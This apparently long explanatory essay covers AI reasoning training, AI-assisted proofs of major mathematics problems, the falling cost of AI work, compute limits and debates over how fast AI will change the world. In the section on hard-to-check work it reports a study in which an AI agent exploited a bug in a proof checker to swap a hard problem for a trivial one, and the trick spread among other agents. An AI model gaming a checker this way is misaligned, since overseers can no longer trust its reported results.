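Games have exact rules and a clear winner. The same method is also used to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare answers or run tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this training raised one model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The model saw no worked solutions during this training, although it had already learned from a great deal of human text.

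Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) doubted that reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* they compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both were given hundreds of attempts. This suggests that the training made the models more reliable at tasks they could already do occasionally. However, school-level problems are a poor test of whether AI will surpass human ability, because people can already solve them. Problems that nobody has solved are a better test, since their solutions can't be in the training data.

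### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians have a good way to check such solutions with Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every step of a proof. The software can't check whether the stated theorem is the one people care about, so a person still has to confirm that.

The best-checked result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people ran the code successfully within about a day. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and several separate programs accepted the proof. The communities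 said they had full confidence in the proof.

Alpöge and AI produced the proof together. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* recounts that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Anthropic's model Claude then "far outpaced" him, in his words, and supplied key steps that he doesn't yet fully understand. The proof therefore shows what a person can do with AI, and is only indirect evidence that AI can meet definitions that require machines to work unaided. Still, AI clearly surpassed him on those steps.

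OpenAI's system apparently worked with less human help on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether equations for the flow of fluids can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents a proof that they can, with a version in Lean. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked for 88 hours and wrote some 130 billion tokens, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. That averages about 13 million tokens per copy, or roughly 40 a second.

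People were also close to an answer. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem, and OpenAI said it began its effort after hearing rumours about their work. Mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) had expected this prize problem to be solved next. The system may therefore have solved a problem that people would have solved fairly soon, which is less impressive than solving one on which nobody was making progress.

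The same mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have learned little from its 166 dense pages. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a proof for the "forced" problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming a breakdown without an outside force, but its proof relied on a numerical certificate they hadn't yet released.

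The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these problems but has not yet awarded either prize. Under its rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying journal, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance, according to the Swedish news report *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* (Dagens PS). The delay reflects these rules and is not a sign of doubt about the proofs. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026 calls the Riemann announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and expects that people will have to work long and hard to understand the proof.

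The results in OpenAI's larger release are much less certain. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and grouped the results it considered significant into 372 families. If each family answers one problem, about 9 per cent of the problems gave a result worth publishing, and some of those results are only partial solutions. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

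Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* said about half of the results had been published without full verification. One of the manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region where the Riemann hypothesis also rules them out, so Alpöge's proof settles that claim even if OpenAI's argument fails. Specialists will need to read the rest of the unformalised results, and it would be a mistake to count all 372 problems as solved.

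Even allowing for many errors, these results make it hard to argue that human data limits how good AI can become at mathematics. They don't show that AI is better than mathematicians at every part of mathematics, which includes choosing good questions and explaining the answers. The people NPR interviewed found OpenAI's proof hard to learn from, as one would expect if training rewards correct proofs more than clear ones, but OpenAI hasn't said enough about the training to confirm that it does.

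### Work that is hard to check

Much professional work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs. No program can decide, for example, whether a business strategy is wise or a research question is worth a year's work. If AI progress depends on quick, reliable checking, AI could become much better than people at proofs while remaining worse at management.

Scientific research mixes both kinds of work. It is easy to check whether the code for an experiment runs, but much harder to check whether the experiment supports an interesting conclusion.

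Even an automatic checker can give wrong results. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group, though some of the other agents objected and organised a boycott. Training that rewarded those agents would have made them better at cheating. Checking becomes harder as AI improves, because people become less able to judge the work themselves.

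But people need feedback too. Sotala lists professions in which experience produces real expertise, including weather forecasting and accountancy, and others in which it seems to add little, including stockbroking and decisions about parole. The second group mostly gives poor feedback. So where AI lacks a training signal, human experts often lack one as well, and AI has a lower level to beat. The argument from hard-to-check work is strongest for skills that people do learn, but slowly and from scattered evidence, such as judging which research projects will succeed. Also, the persuasion experiments used general-purpose models with instructions in a prompt, and persuasion has no answer key.

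Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, expects machines to surpass people eventually but doesn't think language models will do it. He argues that text contains little of what people know about the physical world, and that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He also argues that a model that writes one token at a time will drift from a correct answer because small errors accumulate. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict, in abstract terms, what will happen next, and that use those predictions to plan.

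The argument about accumulating errors now looks weak. It assumes that a model can't notice and correct its mistakes, but the Navier–Stokes system generated 130 billion tokens and finished with a proof that passed its Lean check. The argument about the physical world is stronger, since success in pure mathematics is almost no evidence of whether a model knows how to work in an unfamiliar kitchen. If LeCun is right, AI will need a new method before it surpasses people at everything, which would delay that outcome but not rule it out.

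Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, makes a related but more radical claim, which their paper calls the abstraction barrier. He argues that computation can't discover basic new concepts unless something that has experiences connects symbols to reality. Unlike Searle's claim about consciousness, this one bears on performance. The paper describes it as highly improbable that a model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity. A single person with only that knowledge would almost certainly fail too, so a fair comparison would give the model centuries of experiments and many collaborators. The recent proofs don't settle whether AI can discover basic new concepts, because they answer questions that people had already stated in existing concepts.

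### Will development continue for long enough?

AI could stop improving if developers run out of data. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output tends to make it worse, but developers can have the model generate attempts, check them and train it on the good ones. A shortage of text would therefore do the most damage in fields where output is hard to check, which is also where AI already seems weakest.

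Money and computing power could run short as well. If spending on hardware kept growing about 2.5 times a year, a developer that spent 10 billion dollars this year would spend about 95 trillion in ten years, which is most of the present output of the world economy. So this trend will have to slow well before then. Moving data between thousands of chips is also starting to limit how much of their power a developer can use. Neither problem would necessarily stop progress, because better hardware and algorithms would continue to give developers more for each dollar.

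Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if AI can do research, little more than a year of growth in effective compute might supply 18 times as many artificial researchers. They admit that the extra researchers would speed up only the thinking, since experiments would still take time.

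Finally, people could decide to halt AI development. An accident, a public backlash or a military crisis might lead governments to cap what developers may build. A pause of a few months would make little difference to whether AI eventually surpasses people. A lasting halt would have to bind every country able to train the best models, and each would have an economic and military reason to break it. Genewein and colleagues consider international agreement on this elusive and perhaps unrealistic, but they still think a deliberate slowdown is plausible. Even a permanent halt wouldn't remove the abilities of existing models, so AI would remain ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others.

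## The cost of AI work

"AI is getting cheaper" can refer to at least five quantities:

- the price per token
- the price of a fixed capability, which is the lowest cost of reaching a performance level that stays the same over time
- the cost per completed task, which includes failed attempts and human checking
- the cost of the newest capability, which is what the best performance available at the time costs
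- the cost of AI work relative to the wage of a person who could do it

The cost of a task can fall even as the price per token rises. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). The total cost fell only to about a third, so each token of the newer model must have cost nearly three times as much.

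A low price per attempt can be misleading if many attempts fail. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that repeatedly run programs and read the results to decide what to do next. Given only the original description of one software fault, an agent fixed it 47 per cent of the time on a low "thinking" setting and 99 per cent of the time on higher settings. If attempts are independent, the low setting needs about 2.1 attempts per success, so it saves money only if each attempt costs less than about half as much. Somebody also has to notice the failures. With a more structured description of the same fault, the agent almost always succeeded.

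### What makes AI cheaper to run

Better chips make each calculation cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of computing performance falls by 30 per cent a year, or a factor of about 1.4.

Developers also find ways to get the same answer with less calculation. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate the written reasoning of a large one. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token. Developers can train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

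Serving methods increase the amount of work the same chip and model can do. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's numbers from memory, and one reading can serve many customers at once. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all together, which is faster than writing them one by one. Caching avoids repeating the processing of text the model has already read. It matters most for agents, because they reread a growing record of the job at every step. In the coding tests at low effort, cached input made up 90 per cent of the tokens but only 27 per cent of the bill at the list prices of the Chinese model Kimi K3, while newly written output made up 4 per cent of the tokens and 54 per cent of the bill. These shares imply that an output token cost about fifty times as much as a cached one.

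Competition lowers prices without changing the cost of computation. To separate its effect from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room for a markup. Among the best-value open models, the cost of reaching a given score on the science benchmark GPQA fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by 1.4 to remove the effect of better hardware leaves a factor of about 3.2 for all other technical progress. With closed models included, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year, so competition seems to add only about 15 per cent. But the same comparison on a mathematics benchmark gives a factor of 2.5, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

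Competition also can't lower prices indefinitely, because once sellers have given up their profit margins, prices can fall only as fast as costs. If some sellers are now charging less than their costs to win customers, prices could rise for a while.

### How fast prices have fallen

Some of the largest estimates of falling costs come from token prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that these prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Within the cheapest tier of models, it finds that the price halved every 1.10 years, which would give only a 44-fold fall over six years. The 600-fold figure probably also reflects the arrival of cheaper kinds of model.

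Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found that the token price for a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. In 2026 Epoch AI called this less than ideal evidence. It doesn't account for the long outputs of reasoning models, and it is probably vulnerable to contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data.

Gundlach and colleagues dealt with the first problem by pricing whole benchmark runs. They recovered old token prices from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used. They then fitted this equation:

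log(cost of the run) = a + b × performance + c × time

The coefficient c gives the yearly change in cost at constant performance. The main results exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer who cares about price would ignore it.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90 per cent interval | Yearly fall, all models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
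| Mock AIME (school competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

The paper's summary figure is a fall of five to ten times a year. Software repair is the closest of the three to paid work, and its interval extends below 1, which means the price may have risen. The averages also combine large differences between levels of ability. In the highest range of GPQA scores the price fell 31-fold a year, and in the lowest it fell 1.7-fold.

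The faster estimate, about thirteenfold a year, comes from Emberson and Roodman's *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), a report for Epoch AI. According to Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Emberson and Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Epoch AI uses the figure to argue that AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology.

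Zhu's own estimate is much lower, mainly because it measures how far prices fell at constant capability across all the models on sale, as a national statistician might. Zhu combined 21,024 listed prices with a capability score estimated from 64 benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year, a factor of 1.7, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. The central estimate ranges from 29 to 59 per cent depending on how Zhu treats measurement error and whether the score includes six benchmarks that may be contaminated.

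Almost all of this fall came from new models that were more capable at similar prices. The listed prices of existing models dropped only about 7 per cent a year, so a buyer who stays with the same model saves very little. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026. A long pause in new releases would probably remove most of the decline.

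Zhu's results come somewhat closer to the faster estimates when measured differently. Among models in the top quarter of capability by the standard of January 2025, the lowest price fell about 2.3-fold a year. Buyers also tend to choose models that are better value. For 56 models sold through one marketplace in 2025, Zhu found that prices fell about sevenfold a year when every model counted equally, and more than twentyfold when models were weighted by use.

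A five- to tenfold fall in cost each year seems a reasonable estimate for someone who has a benchmark-like task and always switches to the best-value model. The cost of ordinary work has probably fallen more slowly, because distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

Evidence about the cost per completed task is much thinner. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Using one method, Zhu estimated that the cost rose by about 120 per cent a year from September 2025, and using another, that it fell by about 38 per cent a year from March 2026. The uncertainty intervals for both estimates include no change. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version. The new results can't refute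 the thirteenfold estimate, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Emberson and Roodman's lowest costs over the same period.

### The best available performance

The best benchmark score is getting more expensive to reach, even though the cost of reaching any fixed score is falling. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on the best model at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it as the last one did, the next improvement costs ten times as much.

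These trends rest on only a few record-setting models per benchmark. On GPQA, only about half of the improvement among the best-value models came with higher spending. The share was much smaller on the mathematics and software benchmarks, possibly because developers had improved those skills through training that doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

### Projecting a billion-dollar job

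Genewein and colleagues project that the cost of a billion-dollar job will fall fourfold each year. They multiply about 1.5 for hardware by about 3 for algorithms and round down. The 3 comes from Gundlach and colleagues, so the projection extrapolates less than two years of price data over a decade. The interval around that estimate on GPQA goes down to about 1.5, which would make the total only about 2.3, so the projection is worth redoing with a twofold fall.

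If the cost of a given amount of AI output falls by a factor of f each year, and the number of tokens used per task grows by a factor of g each year, then a set of tasks that costs $1 billion today will cost $1 billion × (g/f)^t in t years.

| Yearly change | After 6 years | After 8 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourfold fall, constant token use | $244,000 | $15,300 | $950 |
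| Twofold fall, constant token use | $15.6 million | $3.9 million | $977,000 |
| Fourfold fall, token use triples | $178 million | $100 million | $56 million |
| Twofold fall, token use triples | $11.4 billion | $25.6 billion | $57.7 billion |

If the price halves each year instead of falling fourfold, the job will cost about a thousand times more after ten years than it would have at the faster rate. If token use also triples every year, the job never gets cheaper.

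Growing token use fits a customer who always moves to the newest model and asks it to think for longer or do something harder. For a job that stays the same, models tend to need fewer tokens over time, as they did on FrontierMath. Genewein and colleagues give cyber-defence as a possible case of growing use, because cheaper AI encourages both attackers and defenders to use much more of it. A company that translates manuals can usually accept last year's quality, but a bank defending its network may need the newest model.

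The bet that the price of matching the best October 2026 model will fall more than a hundredfold by the end of 2030 also depends on the yearly rate of decline. At a fivefold yearly fall, the price would drop about 860-fold by then, far more than the bet requires. At the 2.3-fold rate that Zhu found for the cheapest highly capable models, it would drop only about 34-fold, too little to win the bet. The bet looks favourable because it concerns the cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score, but it could still lose.

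### Comparing AI with a wage

AI often looks much cheaper than a person for tasks it can already do. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate that a task GPT-5 can do would cost $1 to $10, far less than their estimate for a person.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that long tasks are different. He used a chart from METR, a research organisation, that shows how an AI agent's time horizon grows with spending on each task. The time horizon, which METR measures, is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate (here 50 per cent), based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Ord divided the spending by the time horizon to get an hourly cost to compare with a human software engineer's $120 an hour.

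At its cheapest task length, each agent cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3). Hourly costs rose steeply on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task, so a task less than three times as long cost almost 25 times as much. At its time horizon of an hour and a half, the task length at which it failed half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour.

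Hourly costs rise because each agent's performance levels off as it uses more tokens. With human labour, an eight-hour task costs only about eight times as much as a one-hour task. Ord calls this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising. He warns that the chart covers few models and that OpenAI's true costs may have been several times lower, because METR seems to have estimated them from an older model. The dollar figures are now out of date, though the shape of the curves may be less so.

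*Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds a model from Ord's earlier work on reliability. In a simple version, an agent's chance of success halves with every h hours of task length. It then succeeds at a t-hour task with probability 2^(−t/h), and needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average. If the agent costs c for each hour of task length and a person costs w, the comparison is:

agent's cost per success ÷ person's cost = (c/w) × 2^(t/h)

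Suppose the agent costs $4 an hour, the person costs $120, and h is two hours. The agent is then cheaper for tasks of up to about 10 hours. Making the agent ten times cheaper raises that limit to only about 16 hours, while doubling h raises it to nearly 20. Greater reliability can therefore matter more than a lower price on long tasks.

The formula assumes that an agent that fails has to start over. With h at two hours, a sixteen-hour task would take 256 attempts on average. If somebody can check the work every two hours, the task becomes eight short ones that need about two attempts each, and the total cost is only twice that of one perfect run, plus the cost of checking. So long tasks are disproportionately expensive mainly when nobody can check the parts cheaply.

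*The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* raises another objection, that a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much. A thousand people who each work on a project for one hour can't replace an engineer who can run it for six months. Customers might therefore pay an agent more per hour for long work than for short work.

Epoch AI replies that Ord considered only models that were among the best when they came out, so his comparison can't show how quickly each ability gets cheaper after release. It estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In its example, an AI first manages to copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. At the faster rate, the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI concedes that the fall may slow, because models below a certain size probably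 can't be good general agents, and because heavily distilled models seem more brittle.

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord describes the cost of the newest capability and Epoch AI the price of a fixed one. If both are right, there will be a delay between when AI can first do something and when it is worth paying for. If a new ability starts at a hundred times the human cost, it would match the human cost in two years if its price fell tenfold a year, in a little over three years if it fell fourfold a year, and in nine years at Zhu's rate of 40 per cent a year.

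The delay may also grow. Suppose the price of any fixed ability falls tenfold a year, but each year's new abilities start out three times as expensive, relative to the cost of a human doing the same work, as the previous year's did. Each year's abilities then take about half a year longer to become affordable than the previous year's. The best affordable AI keeps improving, but at about two-thirds the pace of the best AI overall.

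When a person has to check an AI's work, further cuts in the AI's price soon make little difference to the total cost. For example, a report might take a person two hours to write at $60 an hour, or $120. If an AI writes it for $1 and the person spends half an hour checking it, the total is $31. If the AI then becomes thirteen times cheaper, the total falls by only 92 cents. A more trustworthy AI would save far more by reducing the time spent checking. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had given six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee.

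The human cost can be hard to measure too. METR looked at a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. A comparison that included an agent's failed attempts but left out a person's would make the agent look too expensive.

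When AI does work that no person can do, its cost can't be compared with a wage, but the work can be expensive per task and still cheap for what it achieves. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the 130 billion tokens used for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would cost $1.3 million. That is a lot for one proof, but perhaps no more than a university would pay ten mathematicians for a year.

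### How many copies could run

To estimate the number of AI workers, *Counting AGIs* divides the compute that will be available by the compute each copy needs. It notes that a hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the American workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that one digital worker writes 100 tokens a second. A chip that produced 5,000 tokens a second in total could therefore run 50 of them. The paper also assumes that a commercial service uses only half its capacity, which leaves 25 workers. Because they can work all 168 hours of the week, they could put in as many hours as 105 people working 40-hour weeks.

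At 100 tokens a second, each copy writes 360,000 tokens an hour, which would cost $3.60 at $10 per million. Input, which the post treats as nearly free, made up about half the bill in the coding tests, so about $7 an hour is more realistic. That is well below most professional wages in rich countries, though an hour of running time may produce more or less than an hour of human work.

A hundred million copies would need four million of these chips. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of one type of AI chip in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate it would take five quarters to ship four million. But the number of chips needed depends heavily on the size of the model. If a superhuman system needed 100 chips for each copy, a hundred million copies would need ten billion chips. There could therefore be few copies of the first superhuman systems, even if later ones became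 as common as office workers.

Published estimates of how many digital workers present models could supply are already large. Denain and colleagues concluded in October 2025 that OpenAI had enough compute for tens of millions, though only on a narrow set of tasks. They also discuss a figure of 7 million, which they call tiny compared with the world's working population. A year later, Epoch AI wrote that the chips and data centres companies were building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Genewein and colleagues note that if effective compute grew tenfold a year for ten more years, it could run ten billion copies for every one today, assuming that each copy stays the same.

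### Chips, electricity and competing demand

The economist Brad DeLong, in *"Agentic AI" Is a Bonfire of the Tokens*, says that chip factories, power grids and the size of the bills are slowing AI agents. Epoch AI reports that demand for chips still exceeds supply, even though Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

The number of copies a chip can run depends on how fast it calculates, how much memory it has for the model and each copy's record of its work, and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Epoch AI therefore built an index of capacity that includes memory and communication. By this measure, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so memory doesn't seem to have made the shortage worse over that period.

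Electricity limits the number of copies more than it raises their price. If a chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, an hour of power at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour costs 15 cents, or less than a cent for each of the 25 copies on the chip. Four million chips would need 6 gigawatts, about the output of six large nuclear reactors. Ten billion chips would need more than four times the electricity the world now generates.

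AI companies also need chips for training. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that a company can't run millions of copies of a model on the chips it needs to train the next one. It could buy or rent more, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. But AI companies would have to outbid the current users, and once they used most of the world's supply, their compute could grow only as fast as that supply.

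A shortage of chips could keep AI work expensive for customers even if it costs very little to produce. Suppose a copy of an AI costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of somebody paid $50 an hour. If there are only enough chips to replace a tenth of the people in that job, their employers will bid against each other, and the price could rise to nearly $50. Most of the saving would then go to whoever owns the chips. Customers would get cheap AI work only once the supply of chips caught up with demand or developers found a way to do the same work with far fewer chips.

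## How much AI can change in the world

Being able to solve problems isn't enough to give AI the power to change the world. Suppose a model designs a battery that holds twice as much energy as today's. Before anybody can drive further on one charge, the project also needs:

- access, because the model needs data and tools, and its design has to reach somebody who can use it
- permission from managers who control the money and regulators who judge whether the battery is safe
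- adoption by car makers, who have to redesign their cars
- physical means, such as factories and metals
- time for experiments, because engineers need to know whether the battery still works after years of charging

A better model may help with all of these, for example by suggesting a quicker test, but it can't supply them by itself. Other changes need far less. An AI system needs almost nothing but access to break into a computer network, so AI could become powerful there long before it transforms the car industry.

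### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the best-known argument that AI's effects will be enormous. It starts from research effort, the amount of thinking that goes into discovery. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. If recent trends continue, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year, because running an equally able model gets about ten times more efficient each year and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold.

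MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, since 2,400 per cent a year is 600 times 4 per cent. The ratio is smaller when measured in doublings: human effort doubles about every 18 years and AI effort would double about every 11 weeks, roughly 80 times as often. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match the combined effort of human researchers within two decades. After that, total effort would grow at close to AI's rate.

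To convert effort into progress, they use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for duplicated work, so ten times as many researchers make progress only about 5.6 times faster. The exponent −2.4 allows for discoveries getting harder as technology advances. For technology to advance ten times as fast, S must first rise 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow 40 per cent a year, instead of 4 per cent, to keep up that pace. After ten years, effort is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620 times its original level, which averages a little under one doubling a year.

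Their conservative scenario easily exceeds this. Even if training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own development, they expect research effort to grow fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. By the equation, that amounts to more than three centuries of progress. (A later passage in the paper gives ten-billion-fold, which doesn't match the paper's own table.) The 25-fold starting rate may be too high. A footnote implies that a tenfold gain in training makes a model only about three times cheaper to run, which would reduce the rate to about eightfold. But the argument requires only about one doubling a year.

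It depends much more on whether extra thinking can make up for shortages of everything else research needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse try giving thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical labour and equipment, which they hold fixed, a weight of 0.3. Thinking would then have to grow about 7,400-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold, and the growth in their conservative scenario is still a thousand times greater than that.

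However, this version assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in this version. If it were 0.25, with the same weights, even unlimited thinking would raise effective research effort by only about half, and technology would advance about a third faster. Nobody knows the right value for research as a whole, but it determines whether the result is a century of progress in a decade or a modest improvement.

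MacAskill and Moorhouse consider another pessimistic version, in which useful work for additional researchers gradually runs out. In that version, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort raises productivity growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, without accounting for discoveries getting harder. They concede that the case is no longer clear if this assumption holds.

They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not unless people agree to slow AI down. Researchers with abundant AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, replace some with simulations, and later use robots to run the rest. They also point out that the average rate of progress can be very high even if some fields hardly advance. That is true, but it means the forecast implies less about AI's power, because a century of progress in mathematics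 and computer science, with none in medicine, would change most people's lives much less than the last century did.

### Explosive growth

Some economic models predict that AI would also make the economy grow far faster. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year. That is about ten times the recent rate and would double the world economy in less than three years.

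In a standard growth model, output is A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. Doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 26 per cent. But if machines can do the workers' jobs, investment can double labour as well as capital. Output then doubles, leaving twice as much to invest in the next doubling. If some of the new machines do research, technology improves too, and each doubling comes sooner than the last.

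In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to this argument, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) adds computing power to the argument. In the model, investment buys compute, an increase in effective compute automates more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment.

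All three works rely on AI being able to replace human labour across most of the economy, including physical labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how strong the incentive to build robots could be with a robot that costs $100,000 and works almost round the clock, replacing about five people who work 40 hours a week. If each person would earn $50,000 a year, the robot does $250,000 worth of work a year, and after $25,000 in running costs it pays for itself in just over five months. This holds only for early robots, since a large supply would push down the price of the work. In 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, so nobody could yet buy the robot in their example.

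### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known opposing view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly but slowly.

In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say that vague talk of "intelligence" and "superintelligence" has confused the debate, and they use the distinction between capability and power to reject the idea that a superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of human work to consist of directing AI.

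Their argument for slow change divides the path from invention to impact into four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation, illustrates them with software:

| Stage | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Methods and capabilities | Language models |
| Products and applications | A code editor with AI |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software |

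AI spreads in stages, and each stage limits how fast it can spread. Companies have to turn a model into a reliable product, users have to learn what it is good for, and organisations and laws may have to change. The last stage is the least predictable. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

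Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For that reason, they wrote little about self-improving AI in their original essay. They don't predict that AI will stop improving, but they expect the world in 2027 to look much like it did in 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045, which makes their view harder to test than the forecast it opposes.

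One of the main replies to this argument, oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, because we would expect a slow start both if AI is like electricity and if AI can't yet replace whole workers but later will.

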